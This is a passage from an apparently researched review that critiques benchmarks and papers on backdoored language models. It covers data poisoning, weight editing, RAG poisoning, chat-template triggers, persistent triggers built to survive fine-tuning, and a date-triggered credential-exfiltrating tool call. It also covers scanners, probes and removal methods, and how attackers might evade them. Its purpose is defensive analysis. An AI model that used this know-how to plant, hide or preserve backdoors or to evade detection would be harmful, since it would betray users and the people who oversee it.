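### Two benchmarks

Liu and colleagues presented ELBA-Bench at ACL 2025, a computational linguistics conference. The benchmark covers 12 attacks, 18 datasets and 12 language models in over 1,300 experiments. Seven of the attacks train an adapter on poisoned data. The other five leave the model's weights unchanged and poison the prompt or the documents that a RAG system retrieves.

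The paper's claim about "optimized learning paradigms" and end users rests on three earlier attacks (virtual prompt injection, BadChain and PoisonedRAG), not on any of these experiments. But Liu and colleagues draw similar conclusions from their own results, including that optimised triggers outperform others, and readers can check these conclusions against their tables.

In *BackdoorLLM*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2024) ran over 200 experiments with eight attacks on six open-weight models. The attacks poison the fine-tuning data, edit the weights, add vectors to the model's internal state as it runs, or poison the worked examples in a prompt. Poisoning the fine-tuning data worked on most models and tasks. Larger models resisted weight editing better, but models with stronger reasoning were more vulnerable to poisoned examples in the prompt.

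BackdoorLLM is smaller than ELBA-Bench, but it has the important advantage of reporting, for most attacks, how often the model produced the attacker's output without the trigger as well as with it.

### Success by chance

In ELBA-Bench, GBTL, which uses gradients to search for a trigger word, had an attack success rate (ASR) of 100% on the SST-2 film reviews with Llama2-7B. BadNets, in which the attacker adds the string "cf", had 51.5%. The reviews have only two labels, so a model that ignored the trigger could also score about 50%, and the BadNets trigger may have had little effect.

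This depends on whether Liu and colleagues left out the items that already belonged to the target class. They don't say, and their formula for the ASR doesn't exclude them. They probably removed these items only from the false trigger test, because the test set for the ASR is larger by exactly one class in all three datasets. For SST-2, they used 400 reviews to measure the ASR and 200 to measure the false trigger rate. For AGNews, which has four categories of news, they used 800 and 600, and for DBpedia, which has 14 categories of encyclopedia entry, 1,400 and 1,300.

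If so, the scores need correcting. Suppose that a test set has $k$ equally common labels, that the model still labels the target class correctly, and that the trigger changes the answer for a share $s$ of the other items. Then

$$\text{ASR}=\frac1k+\Big(1-\frac1k\Big)s\qquad\text{and so}\qquad s=\frac{\text{ASR}-1/k}{1-1/k}$$

The table applies this to the results for Llama2-7B, in percent. SMS is a set of text messages that the model classifies as spam or legitimate.

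| Dataset | Chance level | BadNets, ASR | BadNets, corrected | GBTL, ASR | GBTL, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 50.0 | 51.5 | 3.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| SMS | 50.0 | 54.0 | 8.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| AGNews | 25.0 | 27.4 | 3.2 | 99.6 | 99.5 |
| DBpedia | 7.1 | 7.9 | 0.8 | 99.8 | 99.8 |

Ordinary mistakes could account for all four BadNets scores. On AGNews, for example, the poisoned model mislabelled 4.9% of articles that lacked the trigger. Mistakes at that rate could produce an attack success rate (ASR) between about 20% and 30% without a backdoor. Across five models, BadNets scored at most 5 percentage points above chance in 12 of its 20 tests on these datasets.

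The correction doesn't apply everywhere. For two other datasets, hateful tweets and emotions, both test sets had 400 items, so Liu and colleagues may have left the target class out of both. Where the output is free text, the chance level can be close to zero. In question answering, an attack using a hidden instruction had an ASR of 53% against Llama-2-7B, and they write that it "fails completely". But a model would seldom give the attacker's particular wrong answer by accident, so 53% is fairly successful here, although almost the same ASR on SST-2 means that the attack failed.

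### GBTL against a hand-picked string

The next table averages the ASR of the two attacks over all the models that Liu and colleagues tested on each task. The averages use the published scores, with no correction for chance.

| Task | BadNets (%) | GBTL (%) | Models on which GBTL scored higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (film reviews) | 51.5 | 89.5 | 5 of 5 |
| SMS (spam) | 56.5 | 100.0 | 5 of 5 |
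| AGNews (news topics) | 53.0 | 91.6 | 3 of 5 |
| DBpedia (encyclopedia entries) | 51.9 | 85.1 | 3 of 5 |
| Twitter (hate speech) | 86.3 | 96.0 | 2 of 7 |
| Emotion | 65.6 | 96.0 | 7 of 7 |
| Toxic responses | 68.3 | 34.8 | 0 of 7 |
| Inserting a line into code | 38.8 | 45.3 | 4 of 7 |

GBTL did much better than BadNets on most of the classification tasks. On the Twitter task, its higher average comes entirely from one model, Falcon-7B, on which BadNets scored 7%. On toxic responses, where the trigger should make the model comply with harmful requests, GBTL did worse than BadNets on every model. It scored 27.5% against 44% on Llama2-7B, and 33% against 90.5% on Mistral-7B.

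Liu and colleagues conclude that longer triggers work better when the model has to write text. The two attacks with the highest averages on toxic responses did use longer triggers, a phrase (79.0%) and a pair of sentences (76.3%). But trigger length can't explain why GBTL did worse than BadNets, because both use a single short trigger.

The appendix reports that Liu and colleagues ran the GBTL search only on SST-2, a set of film reviews, and then reused the resulting word for every other task. This seems a better explanation, because there is no obvious reason why a word chosen for its effect on film reviews would help with harmful requests. The benchmark therefore shows that this word transferred badly, but not what a search on harmful requests would have found.

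GBTL's search can't have fitted the word to DBpedia or AGNews either, yet the word usually worked there. Liu and colleagues see this as evidence that optimised triggers generalise. However, the trigger is an ordinary English word, which may be easier for models to learn than "cf". A comparison with a few random ordinary words would help settle this, but the benchmark doesn't include one.

The baseline in ELBA-Bench was also unusually weak. Qiang and colleagues, who invented GBTL, got "cf" to work on Llama2-7b with 40 poisoned examples in 4,000. ELBA-Bench also used 40, but in only 400. BackdoorLLM's version of BadNets, which uses a different made-up word, had an ASR of 100% on sentiment classification with all four models tested. A hand-picked word can work on this task, so the failure of "cf" in ELBA-Bench may be due to the string or the training settings.

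The training settings may also have differed between the two attacks. According to the appendix, Liu and colleagues trained BadNets with ordinary LoRA adapters and GBTL with QLoRA, which stores the model's weights at lower precision. However, a table in the same appendix lists BadNets under QLoRA.

### A ranking that rewards broken models

Liu and colleagues rank the attacks by averaging a score that combines clean accuracy (CACC) with ASR:

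$$\text{Score}=\frac{1}{0.3/\text{CACC}+0.7/\text{ASR}}$$

An attack whose trigger is a misleading instruction, written with the help of GPT-4, scores highest with 95.1. A composite attack that uses two chosen words, one in the instruction and one in the text, comes second with 91.9. GBTL comes third with 89.4. Neither of the top two uses a gradient search, so even by the benchmark's own measure the optimised trigger is not the best.

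The score has two serious weaknesses. It leaves out the false trigger rate, which was 99% for the composite attack on Twitter with Llama2-7B and 100% on four datasets with Mistral-7B. In those tests the backdoor probably responded to one of the two trigger words alone. GBTL's false trigger rate on Twitter never exceeded 14%. The score can also be high for a model that is broken but has no backdoor. A spam filter that labels every message legitimate has a clean accuracy of 50% and an ASR of 100%, which gives it a score of 76.9.

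This seems to have happened in the SMS tests. In the text, Liu and colleagues write that GBTL's clean accuracy on Llama2-7B was about 95% across all datasets, but the figure for SMS is 54.75%. If the model labelled every legitimate message correctly, it identified only 19 of the 200 spam messages. Falcon-7B had a similar clean accuracy (53.75%) and a false trigger rate of 86.5%, which suggests that it labelled most messages legitimate whatever the trigger. Llama2-13B also had a clean accuracy below 56%. GBTL's ASR was 100% on all five models, but only the results for the other two, which had clean accuracies of about 97%, are good evidence that it planted a backdoor on this task.

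### Other claims in ELBA-Bench

The tables don't fully support some of the other conclusions either. Liu and colleagues illustrate GBTL's strength on Twitter with an ASR of 99.5% and a clean accuracy of 93.5%, but these figures come from different models. Llama2-7B had the 93.5% clean accuracy, and its ASR was 88.25%, well below the 99% that BadNets achieved on the same model.

The paper also states that attacks through fine-tuning consistently beat attacks that leave the weights alone. But on SST-2 with Llama2-7B, a hidden instruction in the prompt succeeded every time, while three of the seven fine-tuning attacks succeeded less than 60% of the time. The fine-tuning attacks did better on average, but an attacker needs far more control to carry them out.

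The paper says that BadChain, the attack that adds a false step to worked examples, balances high success with preserved accuracy. But in the school maths test, GPT-4o's accuracy on questions without the trigger fell from 72.5% to 4.6%. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that this happened because they had poisoned every example in the prompt. Without a clean example, nothing in the prompt shows the model that the false step belongs only in answers to questions with the trigger. The prompt therefore makes the model so bad at maths that anybody would notice after a few questions.

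The conclusion about "backdoor optimization" in question answering is based on PoisonedRAG, which had an attack success rate of at least 90% on all nine models and three datasets. But Liu and colleagues used the version of PoisonedRAG that has no access to the retriever and uses no gradient search.

Some of these numbers are also in doubt. The results for Vicuna-13B and Vicuna-33B are identical in all 12 cells, which is almost certainly a copying error. The three PoisonedRAG results for PaLM 2 exactly match those in the original paper, so they may not be an independent replication.

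The most worrying feature of virtual prompt injection is that users trigger it by raising a topic in their own words. ELBA-Bench and BackdoorLLM instead insert a fixed phrase that names the topic, so their scores measure one more hand-picked phrase that somebody would have to add to the user's request. In ELBA-Bench's coding test, the trigger is an explicit instruction to insert the attacker's line. A clean model might well have obeyed the same instruction, so the ASR of 96.4% on Llama2-7B means little without a test on one.

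### What BackdoorLLM's baselines add

A high ASR can overstate a backdoor's effect if the original model already complied with most harmful requests. In BackdoorLLM, backdoors that switch off refusals had an average ASR of 88.9% on Mistral-7B and 89.8% on Llama-2-13B. In tests without a trigger, the unpoisoned Mistral already complied with 84.5% of the harmful requests, while the unpoisoned Llama complied with 10.5%. The backdoors therefore raised compliance by about 4 percentage points on Mistral and 79 on Llama. ELBA-Bench has no results for the original models on this task, so its score of 90.5% for BadNets on Mistral may also overstate the backdoor's effect.

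The baselines are also easy to misread. SST-2 has two labels, so a working sentiment classifier should give the attacker's label to about half of the reviews. When Li, Huang and colleagues tested BadEdit, an attack that edits the weights, the edited models gave that label to around half of the reviews without the trigger. They describe this as a sign that the attack isn't stealthy on small models, and as a remaining vulnerability in larger ones, but their unpoisoned models gave the same label 52% to 59% of the time.

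Their finding that BadEdit works less well on larger models is better supported. On SST-2, the attack success rate without any examples in the prompt was 99.5% for the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 and 60.7% for Llama-3-8B, against baselines of 58.9% and 48.1%. But this shows resistance to only one method, and the Lazarus attack has since edited models of up to 31 billion parameters.

The BackdoorLLM experiments give less support to the idea that stronger reasoning makes models more vulnerable to BadChain. The clearest evidence comes from school maths, where the researchers again poisoned every example. Llama-3-70B then followed the false step 99.2% of the time, but its accuracy on ordinary questions fell from 88.5% to 0.9%. Across the six reasoning tasks, moving from Llama 2's 7-billion version to its 70-billion version raised the ASR on three and lowered it on three. The *Trojans in Artificial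 Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* summarises the benchmark as indicating that larger models might be more vulnerable to certain backdoors. The qualifier "certain" is needed because the weight-editing results suggest the opposite.

A trigger's success also depends on the behaviour the attacker wants to teach. A phrase about the current year had an ASR of 93.3% on Llama-2-13B when the target behaviour was refusal, but 13.2% when it was answering with a negative slant. Li, Huang and colleagues suggest that numbers are too indistinct to make good triggers. That can't be the whole explanation, because the same phrase worked on the same model when the target was refusal.

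BackdoorLLM contains at least one significant error. Its table of defences lists the same starting ASRs for the refusal-removing backdoors as an earlier table lists for sentiment classification. The average is given as 96.1%, but the earlier table gives 84.2% for these backdoors. Five of the six defences left the ASR between 83% and 86%, which looks like a reduction of about 10 to 13 points but is almost no change from the correct starting figure.

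### Which models the benchmarks cover

ELBA-Bench includes commercial models that were widely used: GPT-3.5, GPT-4, PaLM 2 and Claude 3. Liu and colleagues attacked these only through the prompt or planted documents. They ran the seven fine-tuning attacks on open-weight models of 7 to 13 billion parameters. The benchmark therefore provides no evidence of a backdoor in the weights of a commercial model. Its high scores on the commercial models mean that they follow content in their context, including poisoned examples and false documents.

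The developers have since replaced all of these commercial models, and the open-weight ones are also old. Researchers have been slow to adopt newer models. *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) mainly uses the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, from 2023, and *Patcher* (2026) tests a defence on three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters released in 2024. Reusing an old model makes it easier to tell which differences come from the attack, but the results then reveal less about the systems people use.

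*BackdoorAgent* (Feng, Li and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark with newer models. It tests agents on question answering, coding, web browsing and simulated driving. Each attack replaces one component of the agent (its planning, memory or tools) with a version the attacker controls. The table shows the ASR, in percent, for two of the attacks.

| Model | PoisonedRAG, questions | PoisonedRAG, coding | BadChain, questions | BadChain, coding |
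|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 67.4 | 80.1 | 16.5 | 1.0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 81.6 | 92.3 | 26.1 | 41.7 |
| GPT-4o mini | 91.3 | 92.3 | 23.9 | 61.1 |
| GPT-5 mini | 93.5 | 58.7 | 23.9 | 51.4 |
| Qwen3-Max | 86.0 | 64.5 | 23.9 | 58.3 |

Planted documents still worked well on these models. BadChain worked much less well on questions than on most of the coding tests, and the results don't support the claim that more capable models are more vulnerable to it. In coding, it worked best on GPT-4o mini, one of the two weakest models on clean tasks, and hardly at all on Claude Sonnet 4.5. But in web browsing, it succeeded 97.4% of the time on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and never on GPT-4o mini. An average over tasks would hide these differences, and one score is not enough to call any of these models safe or unsafe.

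Some of the accuracy figures from Feng and colleagues don't fit their definition. They define accuracy under attack as success on the same triggered runs that they use for the ASR. For PoisonedRAG on questions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had an ASR of 67.4% and an accuracy under attack of 77.1%. These add up to 144.5%, but the attack aims to produce wrong answers, so the same run can't count towards both. The accuracy figures may come from runs without the trigger, in which case they measure how well the agents worked when not under attack. The tables also lack an ASR for clean agents, so ordinary mistakes could again account for some of the attacks' recorded successes.

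This benchmark includes BadAgent, an attack that requires access to a model's weights, but it still has no BadAgent results for the closed commercial models. It again tests those models only against attacks on the components around them.

*Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* (2026) examines chat templates, a part of open-weight models that the other benchmarks omit. A chat template is a small file, distributed with the model, that arranges a conversation into the text the model reads. An attacker who edits it can add instructions to the context whenever a trigger appears, without changing the weights. Filters on emails and web pages can't catch these instructions, because they enter through the template. The tests cover 3,868 agent runs with three models, including OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-8B. The trigger was a polite, ordinary-sounding phrase that a user might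 conceivably type, though the researchers added it to each request themselves.

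## Finding and removing a backdoor

Ordinary tests rarely expose a backdoor, because a tester who doesn't know the trigger will almost never type it. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens there are about 3 × 10²² possible five-token strings, so even a benchmark of a million questions would almost certainly miss a trigger of that length. Testers are more likely to accidentally use a trigger that is a topic or a tone of voice, but they still have to notice that the answer is slanted.

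The search is a little easier than these numbers suggest, because many backdoors also respond to inputs that only resemble the trigger. In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) tested random subsets of the tokens in a five-token trigger. In a model with 270 million parameters, a single token set off the backdoor about half the time. Llama-3.1-8B often responded to three of the five tokens, but Phi-4-mini was much less sensitive to partial triggers. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) also reports that words other than the original trigger could draw out harmful answers.

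A defender may also have more to work with than the model's answers, such as its training data, its weights or its internal activations.

### Filtering data and inputs

A developer who has the training data can look for poison before using it. The 2024 survey by Liu and colleagues describes a method that looks for words, phrases or sentence structures that occur suspiciously often with one label. If a word appears in $n$ examples, a share $\hat p$ of which have a label that makes up a share $p_0$ of the whole dataset, its score is

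$$z=\frac{\hat p-p_0}{\sqrt{p_0(1-p_0)/n}}$$

Suppose a trigger appears in 40 examples, all labelled positive, in a dataset where half the labels are positive. Its score is about 6.3, far higher than chance would produce. But a word like "wonderful" would also score highly in film reviews, so somebody has to check the list. The method also needs labels, so it doesn't work on free-text answers, and it can't find a trigger that the attacker has kept out of the data. Guardrail models can process free text, but they caught at most 8% of the directly poisoned examples in the agent experiments described earlier.

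Other filters check each input as it arrives. Besides perplexity filters such as ONION, the survey describes perturbation tests, which run the model on several heavily altered versions of an input and compare the answers. If the answers are all the same, a trigger may be forcing them. Attribution methods look for a word with an unusually large influence on the output. The survey gives no detection rates for either kind. Perturbation requires running the model several times per input, and attribution isn't suited to triggers that don't lie in particular words, such as the input's length.

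### Microsoft's scanner

In February 2026, Microsoft released research by Bullwinkel and colleagues on a scanner for open-weight models. The scanner needs only the model's files, and it runs the model without training it or computing gradients.

The scanner first gets the model to leak its training data. Chat models learn from examples that have the same formatting marks around them. Given only the marks that come before a user's message, a model tends to make up a message. The backdoored models often reproduced a poisoned example, including the trigger. The scanner collects 510 such outputs under different sampling settings. It then uses a technique from DNA analysis to find recurring strings, and cuts these into candidate triggers.

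To score a candidate $x$, the scanner puts it in front of several ordinary prompts $p$ and computes

$$\mathcal{L}(x)=\frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{p\in P}\Big[\gamma\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{attn}}(x,p)+\delta\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{ent}}(x,p)+\zeta\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{div}}(x,p)\Big]$$

where $P$ is the set of prompts and $\gamma$, $\delta$ and $\zeta$ are weights. Each term measures something that tends to change when a trigger is present:

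- $\mathcal{L}_{\text{attn}}$ measures attention, the mechanism by which a model decides how much each earlier token matters. In backdoored models, the rest of the prompt paid little attention to the trigger, whose tokens attended mainly to each other.
- $\mathcal{L}_{\text{ent}}$ measures the randomness of the output, which falls when the model becomes nearly certain what to write.
- $\mathcal{L}_{\text{div}}$ falls when the candidate makes the model's usual answer unlikely.

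Finally, the scanner checks whether any of the ten best candidates changes the model's behaviour. For backdoors with a fixed output, it gives the model 24 unrelated questions and measures how much more alike the candidate makes the answers. For backdoors that produce insecure code, the candidate must at least double the rate of vulnerable programs.

Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the scanner on 47 backdoored models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters, 45 of which they had poisoned themselves. It detected 36 of the 41 models that repeat a fixed sentence (88%) and five of the six that write insecure code. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models.

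Thirteen clean models are too few to establish a low false-alarm rate. If the true rate were 20%, there would still be about a 5% chance of seeing no false alarms, and the scanner would be unusable on a public repository with thousands of models. The results for clean models also cover only the fixed-output test. In one of the five insecure-code detections, the scanner found a fragment of code that looked nothing like the trigger but more than doubled the rate of vulnerable programs. Bullwinkel and colleagues count this as an approximate trigger, though the same fragment might make a clean model write worse code.

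The scanner missed five fixed-output models, but in three of them its top candidate was a piece of the attacker's hostile sentence. The software counted these three as failures, though a person reading the candidates would probably have been suspicious.

A more serious concern is that half of the fine-tuning examples were poisoned, so a model that reproduced its fine-tuning data at random would leak the trigger in about half of its outputs. For the fixed-output backdoors, the share ranged from 54% to 95%, depending on the model. At a poisoning rate of 1%, random reproduction would put the trigger in only about 5 of the 510 outputs. The scanner might still work if models memorise poisoned examples especially well, but these experiments don't test it at such low rates.

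*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) gives another reason for doubt. Its researchers sampled 512 outputs from a model whose trigger was obsessive talk about a fictional series, and only one was related to the backdoor. They used a single sampling setting and a trigger with no fixed wording, so the experiment tests the idea behind the leakage step more than the scanner itself.

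Bullwinkel and colleagues write that the scanner assumes no knowledge of the attacker's goal. But they used different loss weights and a different final test for each of the two kinds of backdoor. To scan for a political slant or an unwanted tool call, a defender would need to write another test, which requires some idea of what to look for.

Microsoft acknowledges that the scanner works best on fixed outputs and can miss other kinds of backdoor, including triggers that a model's owner has added to identify copies. According to the paper, the scanner mainly targets fixed triggers, and an attacker could train a backdoor to ignore inputs that only nearly match its trigger. Microsoft recommends using the scanner alongside other defences.

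### Searching for the attacker's output

In *BAIT* (2025), Shen, Cheng and colleagues search for the attacker's output instead of the trigger. Every poisoned example trains the model to follow the first word of the attacker's sentence with the second, then the third, and so on. The model learns this sequence so well that, even without the trigger, it is likely to complete the sentence if its answer to an ordinary question begins with the first word.

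BAIT therefore tries every token in the vocabulary as the first word of an answer, using 20 clean prompts, and follows the continuation that is most probable on average. A clean model usually continues differently for each prompt. BAIT flags a model if the tokens in the continuation have an average probability above 0.9 across the prompts. Twenty prompts can be too few to estimate these averages well. In one backdoored model, the correct second token had an average probability of 0.17 on 20 prompts but 0.68 on a much larger set. When several tokens seem plausible, BAIT looks one step further ahead before choosing.

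In the main tests, Shen and colleagues used BAIT to scan 110 models, half of them backdoored, that they had fine-tuned on two public datasets. The published precision and recall correspond to one missed backdoor and one false alarm. BAIT also correctly classified 20 larger models, including versions of Llama with 70 billion parameters.

BAIT needs only the probabilities of possible next tokens, not the model's weights. OpenAI's interface returned the 20 most likely tokens at each step, which was enough for BAIT to flag three closed models that the researchers had poisoned through the fine-tuning service. It recovered the attacker's output exactly in two of them.

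An attacker who knows how BAIT works can evade it by weakening the links between words. In the researchers' own test, escaping detection this way required altering a large share of the training data. The model lost a third of its score on ordinary tasks, and about one in ten prompts without the trigger set off the backdoor. The more important limitation is that BAIT relies on the backdoor producing much the same output each time, so it has no single sentence to find if a model answers every question about a politician with a different hostile paragraph.

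Bullwinkel and colleagues ran BAIT and ICLScan on their own fixed-output models. ICLScan plants a dummy backdoor through examples in the prompt and measures how readily the model picks it up. The table shows the detection rates in percent.

| Model | Backdoored copies | Microsoft's scanner | BAIT | ICLScan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 270M | 6 | 83.3 | did not finish in 24 hours | 66.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 6 | 66.7 | 42.8 | 0.0 |
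| Phi-4-mini | 12 | 100.0 | 92.3 | 33.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12 | 83.3 | 76.9 | 41.6 |

BAIT did worse here than in its inventors' tests, though the figures are somewhat uncertain. A rate of 42.8% is impossible with 6 models, as are 92.3% and 76.9% with 12. The first rate would fit a group of 7 and the other two a group of 13, perhaps because the calculation included one clean model in each group.

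### Why gradient search fails for defenders

*ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a defender can find a trigger with the same gradient search that attackers use to create one. Three methods based on gradient search never recovered the trigger on a benchmark of about 800 backdoored models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. The defender had the weights and knew which bad behaviour to look for, but had no training data or clean copy of the model.

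They found jailbreaks instead, which also produce the bad behaviour but don't reveal what the attacker planted. Hughes and colleagues do suggest that defenders should be suspicious of a model that is unusually easy to jailbreak, even if they can't find the exact trigger.

A simpler method worked whenever the backdoor itself was effective. The researchers added the true trigger to a list of about 24,000 random tokens, tried each one on about 150 prompts and ranked them by how often the model misbehaved. A real defender wouldn't know the trigger. If it were a single token, they could try the whole vocabulary, which would require millions of answers per model, but they couldn't try every possible phrase. The scanner's leakage step is valuable because it can add a longer trigger to the list.

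Both approaches assume a trigger. *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* (2026) points out that they can't be applied to poisoning that has no trigger, such as training a model to write insecure code in general.

### Reading the model's internal state

A probe is a small classifier that reads a model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing an input. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that probes in earlier research detected, with an AUROC above 99%, when a backdoored model was about to misbehave. AUROC is the probability that the probe gives a random bad case a higher score than a random harmless one. Some of these probes worked even though the examples used to build them didn't contain the trigger.

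Bullwinkel and colleagues object that such methods need prompts that activate the backdoor, which a defender won't have. This is a good objection to using a probe to inspect a model before release, but a probe that monitors a deployed model can be running when someone uses the trigger. The operator would still have to choose a threshold for raising an alarm. Even with a false-alarm rate of 1%, a service handling a million requests a day would get about 10,000 false alarms daily. The high scores also come from models poisoned in the laboratory, and an attacker could train a backdoor to evade a known probe.

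A probe may also miss a backdoor because it tests for the wrong feature. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) studied an 8-billion-parameter model that switches from English to French when its input contains a trigger, a harmless backdoor that its developers planted during pretraining. In the middle and later layers, probes for language still classified the triggered text as English, because the backdoor's signal was separate from the model's ordinary representation of language.

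*LLM Forensics* (2026) had more success with a similar backdoor, using sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into simpler features. These features separated triggered prompts from ordinary ones almost perfectly, but the researchers already knew the trigger. Qin, Hua and colleagues knew only the bad behaviour and tried to work out the trigger from the model's internals. They succeeded with toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

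Comparing a model's weights with a trusted original can reveal a direct edit like Lazarus. But on models that had undergone ordinary fine-tuning, the detector tested on agents flagged nearly every harmless task. Hughes and colleagues also consider it unrealistic to assume that a defender has a clean copy of the model.

### Removal by further training

Clean training does not remove every backdoor, so a company that fine-tunes a downloaded model still needs to worry about detection. Bullwinkel and colleagues cite the best-known evidence for this, *Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger and colleagues, 2024), which found that supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training could all leave a backdoor in place.

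*Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (Cui, Han and colleagues, 2026), presented at the AI conference AAAI, tests whether an attacker can plan for a user's later fine-tuning. The attacker poisons a model, publishes it and has no further control over it. The user then fine-tunes it on clean data.

Their attack, P-Trojan, relies on how training changes the weights. Let $g_c$ be the gradient of the loss on clean examples and $g_b$ the gradient of the loss on triggered ones. A small step of clean training with learning rate $\eta$ moves the weights by $-\eta g_c$, so it changes the backdoor loss by about

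$$\Delta\mathcal{L}_b\approx-\eta\,g_b^{\top}g_c$$

If the two gradients point in similar directions, this change is negative, and the user's training strengthens the backdoor. P-Trojan searches for a trigger that makes the gradients as similar as possible, although it measures them at the model's last layer instead of over all the weights.

Cui and colleagues planted the backdoor in a sentiment task, SST-2. They first fine-tuned the models on clean SST-2 data, then on mathematics and programming data mixed with some clean SST-2 data. The table shows the attack success rate (ASR), in percent, for triggers made of rare tokens, triggers optimised only to produce the attacker's output, and P-Trojan's triggers.

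| Model | Trigger | At release | After clean SST-2 data | After mathematics and programming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | Rare tokens | 100 | 70 | 10 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | Optimised for output | 100 | 91 | 15 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | P-Trojan | 100 | 100 | 99 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Rare tokens | 46 | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Optimised for output | 100 | 4 | 17 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | P-Trojan | 100 | 100 | 100 |
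| Llama-3.2-1B | Rare tokens | 87 | 4 | 2 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Optimised for output | 100 | 77 | 29 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | P-Trojan | 100 | 100 | 100 |

Optimisation helps the attacker here, but how much depends on what they optimise for. A trigger chosen only for its immediate effect worked perfectly at release but mostly failed after the user trained the model further.

The backdoor's near-perfect persistence depends partly on the user continuing to train on the attacker's task. When Cui and colleagues left the SST-2 data out of the last stage for Qwen2.5-1.5B, the ASR fell to 67%, and accuracy on SST-2 fell to 81%. They conclude that users who try to preserve a model's existing skills can preserve the backdoor too. The attack also made this model worse at mathematics, where it scored 41% after the full training, compared with 59% for a model without a backdoor. All three models are tiny by current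 standards.

Similar gradients can't fully explain the results either. On a scale from −1 to 1, the similarity was 0.60 for P-Trojan and 0.20 for rare tokens. Both values are positive, so by the formula clean training should have strengthened both backdoors, but the rare-token backdoor lost 30 points. The formula holds only for small steps, and gradients at the last layer may not represent those in the rest of the model well.

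The paper also reports persistence of up to 100% for BadEdit, an attack that edits weights. Persistence here is the ASR after training divided by the ASR at release. But on the two models where persistence reached 100%, BadEdit's ASR was about 50% at release. If its target was one of the two sentiment labels, as in the BackdoorLLM benchmark, chance alone would produce an ASR of about 50%, so those models may never have had a working backdoor.

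### When clean training works

Clean training works best when it directly contradicts the backdoor. Souly and colleagues nearly eliminated the German backdoor in Pythia by training the model on German questions answered in English. A user rarely has such examples, because writing them requires a good guess at what the attacker planted.

Otherwise, clean training can weaken a backdoor only as a side effect, and is more likely to do so if it covers the same task as the backdoor. Retraining on clean reviews removed most of GBTL's effect on sentiment, and the same kind of data weakened the rare-token triggers in the table. The command-line agents poisoned in pretraining kept their backdoor through three stages of clean training, but that training probably contained few if any of the file paths that triggered it. The length backdoor also partly survived training on a different task.

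Retraining on clean data that covers the same task as the poison doesn't always remove a backdoor. Boisvert and colleagues retrained backdoored web agents on clean data from the same source as the poison, and the attack success rate stayed at 100%. In that test, the attacker trained the base model. Such an attacker can use far more poison or choose a trigger that lasts, as P-Trojan does, while someone who slips a few examples into another company's dataset has to rely on the ordinary training process.

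### Planting a second backdoor to remove the first

In *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026) tested a way to remove a backdoor without knowing its trigger. The defender plants a second backdoor with a known trigger, then trains the model to behave normally when that trigger appears, hoping that this also removes the original backdoor.

They ran 115 experiments on Qwen3-8B agents with backdoors that deleted files, sent out data or transferred money. Planting the defender's second backdoor erased about 56% of the originals. In some of the other cases, the attacker's trigger set off the defender's action instead. After the defender unlearned the second backdoor, the original's attack success rate was below 5% in 35 of 40 runs. When a model had several original backdoors, planting another erased only 36% of them, but unlearning it still removed 19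 of the 21 tested.

This is promising, but the original and defensive backdoors were unusually alike. The researchers built both from the same set of triggers and actions, and trained the model to write a recognisable phrase whenever it detected a trigger. A real attacker's backdoor may have less in common with the defender's. Traces of the original trigger also remained in the model's middle layers after its behaviour had returned to normal, and it isn't clear whether further training could revive the backdoor.

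Defenders can also alter the model's weights or activations directly. The survey by Liu and colleagues describes pruning neurons linked to a backdoor and averaging the suspect weights with those of a clean model from the same family. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* reports that latent adversarial training improved backdoor removal in the models tested, without knowledge of the trigger. In *LLM Forensics*, switching off certain features suppressed the triggered output, but the features that detected the trigger didn't necessarily control that output, so a defender who can detect a trigger may still not know what to remove.

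### Who can use these defences

A developer can use all of these methods because it has the training data, the weights and earlier versions of the model. Only the developer can remove poison before training.

A company that runs an open-weight model has the weights but usually not the training data. It can scan the model, monitor its activations and fine-tune it. A company that uses a closed model through an API can't inspect the weights or activations, but the BAIT scanner may still work if the provider returns token probabilities.

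Either company can check what an agent does. *SilentCall* (2026) describes an agent that does its normal work but adds a tool call that sends out credentials whenever the system date is in 2026. A company that tested it with an earlier date would see nothing wrong. Checking each tool call before it runs could catch the extra one, without needing the weights or the training data.

Someone using a chat interface usually sees only the text of the answer, so they can't use the scanners, probes or retraining. They can reword a request, which might remove a trigger hidden in a template they copied. They can also put correctly answered examples in the prompt. In four models poisoned with GBTL, this protected one well and the others much less. Neither method helps much if the trigger is the subject they want to ask about.

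## What users are exposed to and what reduces it

A high attack success rate (ASR) doesn't tell users how likely a backdoor is to harm them. For harm to happen, the model in use has to have a backdoor, the trigger has to occur, the attacker's chosen behaviour has to follow, and nobody must catch it in time. If the model is known to have a backdoor, the expected number of harmful sessions is

$$H=N\,q\,s\,(1-c)$$

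where $N$ is the number of sessions, $q$ is the share of them that contain the trigger, $s$ is the success rate when the trigger is present, and $c$ is the share of successful attacks that somebody catches.

### Two invented backdoors

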